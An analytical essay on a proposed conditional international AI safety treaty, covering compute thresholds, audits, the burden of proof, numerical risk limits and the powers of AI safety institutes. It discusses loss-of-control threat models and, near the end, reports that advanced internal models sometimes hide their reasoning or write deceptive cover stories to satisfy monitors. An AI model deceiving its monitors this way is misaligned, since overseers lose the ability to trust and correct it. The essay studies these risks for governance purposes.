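# Scholefield, Martin and Barten's proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty

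## How Barten moved from an AI pause to a conditional treaty

The conditional AI safety treaty is a proposed international agreement on the most advanced AI models. Countries that joined would audit every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Development could continue unless public testing bodies found a model's risk unacceptable, in which case member countries would pause that model. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a March 2025 preprint by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, sets out the proposal. Most of the paper reviews proposals others have made since 2023, covering their risk thresholds, requirements for developers, legal forms and methods of checking compliance. The paper's own recommendations fill only the last few pages.

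Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit in Amsterdam; Samuel Martin is independent. Barten, who has a background in physics, sustainable energy and data science, founded the Observatory in May 2021 and directs it. It aims to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. He told Fleming (2024), in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?*, that he started it after a London lecture by the futurist Anders Sandberg, who thought it not unlikely that humanity would die out through its own technology. The treaty proposal took shape in opinion articles before it appeared in a paper. TIME published four of Barten's articles between February 2023 and November 2024.

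The danger behind all of them is loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Barten says that even a system that isn't hostile could cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, much as humans have wiped out animal species while producing food. He also described to Fleming a slower version, which worries him less. In it, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that seem to behave well, then circumstances change, and by then nobody is in a position to resist the systems. Scholefield and colleagues class loss of control as one kind of malfunction, and note that experts disagree about how likely or how near it is.

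### The trigger for a pause, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Barten and Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, wrote that governments should immediately forbid the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. They proposed setting the limit by the amount of computation used in training and adjusting it as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain, home to the leading labs, could act first, and a treaty could follow at the summit Britain was planning for that autumn. Training above the limit could resume only after regulators were convinced that a model would not lead to a takeover or an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves AI at a runaway pace. Barten and Meindertsma also wanted researchers to have "decisively solved" alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to human values.

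By May 2024, Barten had raised the capability threshold for a pause. In *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late*, he argued that governments must make labs pause when capabilities reach "near-takeover levels" if nobody has a satisfactory alignment plan by then. He did not explain how to measure those levels or say who would recognise them. He wanted governments to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, but gave them no part in the decision to pause.

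When Fleming interviewed Barten in October, he pointed out that Barten had called for a pause beyond GPT-4. Barten answered with a different plan, in which leading AI nations would pause training runs above a certain size if and when capabilities came too close to loss of control. The institutes would judge when that was. He suggested measuring size in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations a training run performs. Because nobody is likely to know exactly where loss of control begins, he wanted a large safety margin below that point.

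On 15 November, ten days after Donald Trump's election victory, Barten published the plan in TIME as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The article left out training size and relied entirely on the institutes. He wrote that they already knew how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, were independent of the mostly private labs. He also distanced himself from PauseAI, his ally the year before. He observed that many people found a global pause politically unpalatable because human-level AI might still be a long way off and the technology could do a lot of good in the meantime.

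Under the 2023 proposal, any model above the compute threshold would have been forbidden unless regulators made an exception. In their 2025 paper, Scholefield and colleagues brought back the threshold, but only to select which models the institutes examine. The institutes then decide which of those must stop, based on their judgement of risk. The paper widened the grounds for stopping beyond loss of control, which was the basis for the pause in Barten's articles. An institute may also object because of another malfunction, or because of malicious use such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon.

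Two months later, in the South China Morning Post, Barten addressed the plan to Trump and Xi Jinping, whose signatures it needs. The United States and China had just cut their tariffs on each other, and he argued that countries able to bargain over trade could bargain over AI. He wanted the international network of AI safety institutes to admit China. As an incentive for Beijing, he suggested that once there was a deal, computing power could be governed on equal terms instead of through hardware controls imposed by Washington alone.

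The 2023 proposal would have barred everyone from training a stronger model until regulators allowed it, while the treaty would let anyone do so until an institute objects. Barten told Fleming that the treaty "only kicks in" when capabilities get too close to loss of control. In the 2025 version, that is true only of the pause. Audits, reporting and inspections would begin well before any model was dangerous, so even a government that believes the danger is decades away would have to accept them.

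### Why a treaty, and why a conditional one

Barten's argument begins with the claim that alignment research advances much more slowly than AI itself. His articles give little direct evidence of the relative speeds. They cite models that pursue the wrong goal outside their training conditions, OpenAI's own description of alignment as an open research question, and the departure of leading alignment researchers from that company in 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. This figure measures effort rather than results, but it is consistent with Barten's claim.

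Even if the engineers succeed, someone must choose a superintelligence's values. Barten and Meindertsma write that what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants from it may differ completely from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. An academic theory such as utilitarianism might conflict with what most people care about, and a system that followed people's actual wishes would need a way to combine them. Barten worries that a few politicians or chief executives would end up with the power. He was a little less pessimistic with Fleming, and allowed that democratic aggregation of individual preferences might serve as an input.

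Barten's most distinctive argument is that building an aligned AI makes nobody safe as long as somebody else can build a powerful unaligned one. He made it in an August 2023 post, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a solution called a pivotal act, in which the first aligned AI does something drastic, such as melting the world's AI chips, so that nobody can build a rival. Barten noted that the labs did not appear to be planning one.

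Barten explained his reasoning in 2025, in reply to a reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. He argued that if many developers have human-level AI, one of them will eventually act in bad faith or fail to align its system. If attack is easier than defence, the aligned systems cannot stop the dangerous one, however many there are. Anyone who says that an alignment project lowers existential risk must therefore assume that defence has the advantage. Barten listed some exceptions. The first human-level AI might improve so fast that it blocks every rival, or it might carry out a pivotal act. States might deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Regulation, such as a conditional treaty, might also keep anyone from building an unsafe system, in which case neither alignment nor a defensive advantage would be necessary.

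That last step works only if the treaty covers everyone. Barten calls his "sooner or later" a Murphy's law for human-level AI, and by the same law inspectors will sooner or later miss a dangerous project. Missing even one would leave the world depending on defence again. Relying on enforcement instead of defence may well be the better bet while only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, but Barten himself expects better hardware and algorithms to make enforcement harder.

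Barten thinks a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could bring human-level AI within a few months of training, so the rules have to exist beforehand. In May 2025 he contrasted the forecasts of some chief executives and academics, as short as two to three years, with those of sceptics who thought it could take a decade. An immediate ban gives up a lot if the sceptics are right, but waiting until the danger is plain leaves no time to negotiate if they are wrong. A treaty that countries sign now and that restricts development later suits both forecasts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had compared the debate to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Even someone who shared that view would lose fairly little by signing, apart from the cost of the audits.

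The remaining step concerns rivalry between the United States and China, which may each refuse to regulate alone for fear of giving the other an advantage. A treaty is the usual way to resolve this. Barten cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as proof that Chinese firms were close behind, and in some respects ahead. Scholefield and colleagues add that the harms would cross borders, and that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take several countries. Barten did not think agreement was near. He told Fleming in 2024 that a treaty might be too early rather than too late, because the Observatory's own research found that only 15% of Americans were aware that AI might cause human extinction, up from 7% a few years before.

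Barten gives more premises than the case for the treaty needs. It only requires that advanced AI could escape control or enable someone to cause mass harm, and that nobody can promise a technical remedy in time. The agreement is conditional because the timing is uncertain, and rivalry is why it has to be a treaty. The arguments about conflicting values and about offence and defence are unnecessary. They are reasons to distrust alignment even after it succeeds, but an institute only has to judge the risk of the model it is assessing. Someone optimistic about alignment could therefore support the treaty and expect every model to pass.

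The claim that AI could escape human control is open to dispute. Barten and Meindertsma had compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who would win even though his opponent could not predict his moves. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the cleverer side can lose if the other starts from a strong enough position, and that even a chess engine is beatable once it has lost its queen. The objection is fair and makes defeat less certain, but a treaty against unacceptable risk does not require certainty. The 2025 paper also cites the risk of misuse, which does not require AI to escape control.

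### If-then commitments and Anthropic's change of policy

The conditional form predates Barten's proposal. In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, so that requirements tighten if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. Until such regulation existed, they asked the major companies to make if-then commitments, which are promises to take specific safety measures if specific dangerous capabilities appear in their systems, and to submit these to independent scrutiny. They asked more of governments, including readiness to halt a system's development in response to worrying capabilities. Barten presents his treaty as building on the if-then commitments, although it resembles the paper's requests to governments at least as closely.

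In the *South China Morning Post* he cited a second precedent, the responsible scaling policies that many leading labs had already adopted. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, matching safeguards to levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued that responsible scaling and other voluntary commitments would not be enough.

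Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), earlier versions had promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites a collective action problem, in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on.

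Two promises to delay survived, and both depend on competitors. They concern what the policy calls highly capable models, roughly those able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
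- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Outside those cases, Anthropic has not committed to pausing. It clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change more bluntly as the end of a pledge to pause. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some participants debated whether if-then commitments had ever implied pausing unilaterally. Anthropic's earlier policy seems to have implied this, since the company says the commitment held regardless of what others did.

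The precedent is now much weaker evidence that a developer will keep a promise to stop than it was when Barten cited it. Anthropic's retreat strengthens the case for a binding treaty, because its reason for retreating is Barten's coordination argument, applied to companies instead of states. Anthropic writes in its policy that the recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers, under standards that countries harmonise. A working treaty could also revive the second of the surviving promises, because it would give Anthropic evidence that its competitors were being careful. Anthropic's argument deserves some discount, since a company has an interest in saying that it cannot be expected to act alone.

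Another of Anthropic's reasons for the change also poses a problem for the treaty. Anthropic (2026) reported that models had approached its thresholds, but no one could tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Even an extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Public institutes would face the same difficulty even if China signed the treaty.

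On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no pledge obliged it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to Barten's 2024 distinction between a general pause and a conditional one, though Amodei was describing legislation and Barten a treaty.

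### The five provisions

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with five provisions. First, models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation would come under oversight, and the AI safety institutes would set and revise that threshold. Second, these models would have to undergo audits, consisting of evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful behaviour). Public bodies with access to the model's inner workings would carry out some of these audits, and if the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the countries bound by the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused. Third, the models' developers would have to pass security and governance audits, which would cover information security, risk management and safety culture and could be carried out by accredited private firms. Fourth, cloud computing providers would have to identify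 their customers and report, as best they can, how much computation each one uses. Fifth, states would verify compliance through the compute supply chain, using customs and financial data, reports of hardware sales, remote monitoring of data centres, on-site inspections and, if further research makes it practical, components that track the chips.

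## The first condition: a compute threshold

The treaty's oversight begins with a count of the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so regulators can know in advance which models they will need to examine. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this as the main reason for counting FLOP. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and drafted its own treaty for that purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

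The count is informative because models tend to improve as developers use more computation to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

Compute is also easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. It is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier research. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which few companies make, so authorities can find the chips, deny them to a developer and count the operations they perform. A threshold based on the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, would track compute but be harder to monitor. Nobody has a standard measure for the quality of training data,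 and expected capabilities are hard to predict.

### The proposed figures

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty under which states would regulate developers above 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit all development above 10²⁴ FLOP. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested that states license the development of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but gave that number only as an example. Scholefield and colleagues compare these proposals with a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, a proposal from PauseAI and three pieces of American and European law. The table shows how each scheme would treat a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one and a half times the estimate for GPT-4.

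| Scheme | Threshold in FLOP | A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ for regulation, 10²⁴ for a ban | Illegal for everyone |
| Bilge | 10²³ for all but one international laboratory, 2.5 × 10²⁵ for a ban | Illegal for everyone |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴, as an example | Needs a licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵, alongside other metrics | Depends on safety evaluations |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Legal, with extra duties for "systemic risk" |
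| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Below the reporting threshold |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to the AI safety institutes | Audited if above their figure, paused if the risk is unacceptable |

Of the three legal thresholds, only the European one is in force. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order in January 2025. California's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ figure but also counts the computation a developer uses to refine a model after the original training run.

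The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 100,000, mostly because the schemes use them for different purposes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that, as of March 2025, models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have capabilities that were difficult to predict, and models around 10²⁵ might already be dangerous. It describes 10²⁴ as the most cautious threshold, but one that risked burdening developers unnecessarily. The threshold can be high in a law that only requires reports, but it has to be lower in a law meant to prevent a dangerous model from ever existing. Miotti's threshold was low enough that it would have brought GPT-2, a model from 2019, under regulation.

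Later proposals differ on how much compute should trigger a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and the four that give numbers have thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's choice, to 10²⁷. Miotti's own later proposal is among those at 10²⁷, a thousand times the threshold for a ban in the 2023 draft. It would regulate the run in the table instead of forbidding it.

### Laboratories above the threshold

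Some schemes reserve the most powerful models for a single international laboratory. *Taking control* calls this laboratory the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). Only MAGIC could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, in a closed facility with an isolated network. Companies could develop models between a lower threshold and 10²⁴ FLOP if they gave regulators positive evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Only MAGIC could therefore legally carry out the run in the table.

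Bilge's equivalent is the Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL), which would develop models above 10²³ FLOP and research alignment. Nobody, including JAISL, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose similar tiers based on risk instead of compute. A joint laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level of risk, and development would stop at an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of control existed.

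A shared laboratory would let research on powerful models continue without a race between companies. Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless refuse to exempt it. They give no reasons, but the refusal makes sense. International ownership does not make a model any easier to control, and if nobody knows how to build such a model safely, neither do the consortium's scientists. Miotti's draft treaty contains no exemption either. An exemption is also less necessary under a conditional treaty, which bans nobody in advance, than under a ban, which would stop the research entirely unless somebody had permission to do it.

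Scholefield, Martin and Barten would ideally apply the same rule to governments, covering public and private models for civilian or military use. Miotti's treaty is equally broad, but such breadth is unusual. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack leave out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need separate rules. The EU AI Act excludes systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exclusions across its sample. If the danger is loss of control, a military exemption is hard to justify, since an army's model could escape just as a company's could. The exemption would also give a government an easy way to move a project out of the institutes' reach.

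### Leaving the figure to the institutes

Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect" and leave the right level to further research. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other metrics.

Leaving the number out of the treaty lets the threshold keep up with the technology. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is the source for much of the paper's case, think regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months. Governments could hardly renegotiate a treaty that often. Negotiators also avoid arguing over a question that has no exact answer. In its comments on a California policy report, LawAI, a legal research institute, compared setting a threshold to setting a speed limit. Choosing 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but governments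 still set a limit.

On the other hand, governments would be signing without knowing whom the treaty covered, because the institutes would set the threshold afterwards. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. A threshold there could cover universities and small companies, while one at 10²⁶ would affect only the best-funded developers. The institutes are national bodies, and each government may prefer a threshold that suits its own companies. The paper gives no rule for settling such disagreements.

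The proposal also doesn't say whether revisions should raise or lower the threshold. Miotti expects thresholds to come down as algorithms improve, and the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a procedure to lower them. But CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* proposes raising a threshold of 10²⁵ once models above it have proved safe, to keep attention on systems nobody yet understands. Both approaches are reasonable, though an institute short of staff would have reason to prefer the second, since a higher threshold leaves fewer models to assess.

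Scholefield, Martin and Barten could have proposed a provisional compute threshold for the institutes to revise. Governments would then have known roughly what they were agreeing to, and the treaty would have kept most of its flexibility. Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and lets a technical secretariat change the number. Miotti's treaty also starts with figures, which member states would review at least once a year. Even the laws that Scholefield and colleagues cite as precedents for revision begin with a number and name an official body to update it.

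### Compute as a proxy for risk

The most predictable weakness of a compute threshold is that algorithms improve. MIRI cites 2024 research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and says newer data suggest a much faster decline. Even at the slower rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take about 10²⁴ in two years. If the institutes revised their threshold every two months, the compute required would still fall by about a sixth between revisions.

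A fixed compute threshold can miss models near the frontier. MIRI estimates that two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively, and describes both as near the frontier. Both fall below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵, and R1's figure is around a fifth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. A treaty with the European threshold would have left R1 unexamined, even though Barten cites DeepSeek's success in arguing for a treaty.

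Compute still matters, and developers use enormous amounts of it to get ahead. But it indicates capability more reliably for models built at the same time with similar methods than for models built years apart. MIRI says compute tracks capability reasonably well, especially when algorithms are not improving.

A second difficulty is that developers no longer spend all the relevant compute on the initial training run. They also use compute to refine models afterwards, in post-training, and a model can use more at inference by working through a question at length before answering. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count post-training or inference compute. Post-training compute is easier to include. SB 53 adds it to the total, and MIRI gives it a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, which would also apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

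A compute threshold handles inference badly, because inference happens every time someone uses the model. A model could stay below the threshold during training and become more capable later, when a customer pays for longer reasoning. Regulating the speed of the hardware as well would partly address this. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* do so, starting at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹⁸, the run in the table would take nearly a year, so anyone who wanted to finish it sooner would need faster hardware and would come under oversight, whatever the run's total compute. The same limit would apply to a large cluster that only ran finished models.

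Distillation also conceals compute. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating its training. Much of the new model's ability depends on the compute used to train the stronger one, but a simple count for the new model includes none of it. The institutes could add the compute from both training runs, but they would have to find out where the training data came from, which is much harder than counting operations.

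Sara Hooker makes the broader criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Scholefield and colleagues, she argues that compute is a limited proxy for risk because scaling laws are only empirical observations. They count her among the researchers who want thresholds to combine several metrics. Heim and Koessler answer that a compute threshold is an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study, and that other evidence is then needed to show whether those models are dangerous.

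That defence suits the conditional treaty better than an outright ban. Miotti's scheme would ban even a harmless model above 10²⁴ FLOP, while the conditional treaty would only require its developer to undergo audits. But the filter would miss a dangerous model below the threshold. No institute would have to examine it, so the treaty's second condition, a finding of unacceptable risk, would never apply. Better algorithms, longer reasoning and distillation all cause the filter to miss dangerous models.

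The institutes should therefore set the threshold well below the frontier and accept that many of the models they audit will be harmless. They could also measure "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for gains in algorithmic efficiency. The paper only briefly mentions that the institutes may add other metrics, but this permission is important because an institute could use it to audit a model like R1 based on its test results.

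MIRI would go further and restrict research on algorithms, so that monitored training runs could use only methods that existed before its agreement took effect. Even with that restriction, MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with less compute. Scholefield and colleagues propose no such limits, so their institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same capabilities, and audit more developers each time.

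## The second condition: a finding of unacceptable risk

A developer can still train a model above the compute threshold, but must let auditors examine it during training, at intervals that the AI safety institutes approve. Tests just before release would come too late if the model were already dangerous on the company's own network.

### From evaluation to pause

Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send it questions and read the answers, as any customer could. White-box access also lets them train the model further and examine its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while working on an answer) and its gradients (which show how changing the weights would change the output). Grey-box access covers only part of this. Scholefield and colleagues want public bodies to run evaluations with grey-box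 or white-box access. An auditor who can retrain a model can remove its refusals and test the abilities they hid, as a thief might do with stolen weights.

Developers know their own models best, and some say this makes them better at drawing out a model's full abilities, but they also have an interest in a reassuring result. Private evaluators could still run routine benchmarks, which need only black-box access, while public staff with security clearances handle the tests for critical risks, which need deeper access. An institute may get that access only to models built in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. China would find it much harder to accept an American institute's results for an American model.

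Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. The governance audit includes safety culture, an idea from the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses it by visiting plants, reading documents and interviewing staff about how they understand the risks. Scholefield and colleagues propose no penalty for failing either audit, since only a model's risk can lead to a pause. An institute could presumably count poor security towards that risk, because a model that is easy to steal is easier to misuse.

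The institutes may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. The simplest kind argues that the model cannot do the harmful thing, and cites evaluations in which it failed to do so. Britain's institute and the research centre GovAI have published a template of this kind for cyberattacks. The argument no longer applies once a model acquires the ability, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards will prevent the harm. Researchers hope that safety cases will eventually be based on mathematical models and formal proofs.

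Finally, the institutes judge the model. If they find its risk unacceptable, the states parties must see that its development pauses.

### The burden of proof

Scholefield, Martin and Barten write that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". In the next sentence they ask states to act only if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk". These standards agree when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, a model would fail the first without triggering state action under the second.

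Suppose an institute tests a half-trained model that answers expert questions about viruses. Nobody has checked whether the model could help a novice make a virus, and a proper trial would take months. Without that trial, the institute cannot determine whether the risk is acceptable or unacceptable. The treaty does not require a pause in this case, so training continues, and by the end of the trial the developer has a stronger model that needs its own trial. Anthropic described much the same difficulty with its own models when it rewrote its policy.

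Scholefield and colleagues discuss the work of the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger. He points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is a long way from building a weapon. He therefore wants tests strong enough to persuade the public and policymakers that a pause is justified, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. A government about to halt a very expensive project would certainly want such evidence. But it is hard to imagine an equivalent trial for loss of control, because a fully convincing demonstration would itself be close to a loss-of-control accident.

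Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. They accept that nobody can do this yet, and suggest that regulators might settle for broader risk assessments. If an institute insisted on this proof, every model above the threshold would fail and the conditional treaty would become a ban.

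Barten's position in 2024 was closer to Miotti and Wasil's. His article in TIME would have allowed more general models "if labs can demonstrate to a regulator" that the risk was low enough. The 2025 paper partly retains this idea in its safety cases, but only as something the institutes may ask for. One added sentence could require the institutes to be convinced before development continues past each evaluation. The treaty would then be more like the 2023 proposal, which also made developers wait for regulators' approval, but a government that thinks the danger is remote would be less likely to accept it. Without that sentence, developers can continue when the institutes are unsure about the risk, which is the most likely result of testing a new model.

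### A limit in numbers

With a numerical limit, developers would at least know what they have to demonstrate. Barten's 2024 article suggested a loss-of-control risk below "say, 0.002% per year", which he described as the safety threshold accepted for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper sets no limit of its own. As an example from another industry, it cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of less than one instance of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, or 0.01% a year, which is five times Barten's figure.

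Core damage and loss of control also differ in severity. Core damage means a reactor's fuel has been badly damaged, but the containment building may still keep the radiation in. Loss of control has no comparable safeguard, and Barten believes it could end in human extinction. A limit borrowed from reactors is therefore generous to AI developers.

Both limits apply to a single model or reactor, so the total risk grows with the number of them. If each of *n* models independently has a yearly risk *p*, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 models, this gives:

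| Limit per model | One model, one year | 100 models, one year | 100 models, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barten's 2024 figure | 0.002% | 0.20%, or about 1 in 500 | 2.0% |
| US goal for core damage | 0.01% | 1.0%, or about 1 in 100 | 9.5% |

Over fifty years, 100 models at Barten's limit would have a 9.5% chance of at least one loss of control. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Not every loss of control would end in extinction, but the comparison shows how quickly risk adds up even under a limit that looks strict. To keep the combined risk from 100 models to 0.002% a year, the institutes would have to limit each one to about 0.00002%. Barten warns that with enough developers, one of them will eventually fail, so he has good reason to want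 a limit on the total risk.

Real models are not independent, because developers use similar methods and data. If every model truly met its limit, shared weaknesses would make the chance of at least one failure lower than in the table, though several models might fail together. A shared error in the estimates is more worrying, because if the institutes' tests all missed the same weakness, every model could exceed the limit at once.

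Nobody can measure risks this small by observation. To show with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 0.002%, an institute would need about 150,000 model-years without an accident. Reactor engineers face the same problem, so they calculate the risk instead. They estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. A language model has no comparable list of parts. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

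Any risk figure in a safety case would therefore be mostly expert judgement. It could still be useful, because a developer who claims a 0.002% risk has to state assumptions that an institute can challenge. But no existing method could distinguish a model with a 0.002% risk from one with a 0.01% risk, or probably even from one with a 1% risk.

### Whether the institutes can decide

Barten's 2024 article left the institutes to decide how close to loss of control is too close. He reposted it on a forum under the title TIME had given it, which announced a solution. A reader called the title clickbait because the institutes would have to work out the crucial details later. Barten changed the title and replied that he wanted to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

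Treaties often leave technical details to experts, so Barten's answer is partly fair. But the decision to pause is political as well as scientific. Institutes can estimate how risky a model is, while governments should decide how much risk the public should bear. Barten's paper leaves both to the institutes. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Governments could keep that decision by writing the acceptable level of risk into the treaty and asking the institutes only whether a model exceeds it.

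Evaluators cannot reliably do even the scientific part. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a prompt can change a model's results considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They quote Britain's institute saying that evaluations cannot yet be used to certify a system as safe. Governments are still building basic tools. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Better grades would help, but they measure performance, and Righetti objects that performance on a test does not establish that a model is dangerous.

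More capable models may also be harder to test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, auditors learn less from what a model writes as the potential for harm grows. This strengthens the case for white-box access, although access to a model's activations only helps auditors who can interpret them.

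The institutes would also need powers they lack. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is probably the strongest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and count similar bodies in ten other countries. But it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that it is not a regulator and lists gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, legal rights to access models and any power to halt deployment.

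According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026 that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This power would provide the access that the treaty's audits need, but it may be hard to enforce against a company in California.

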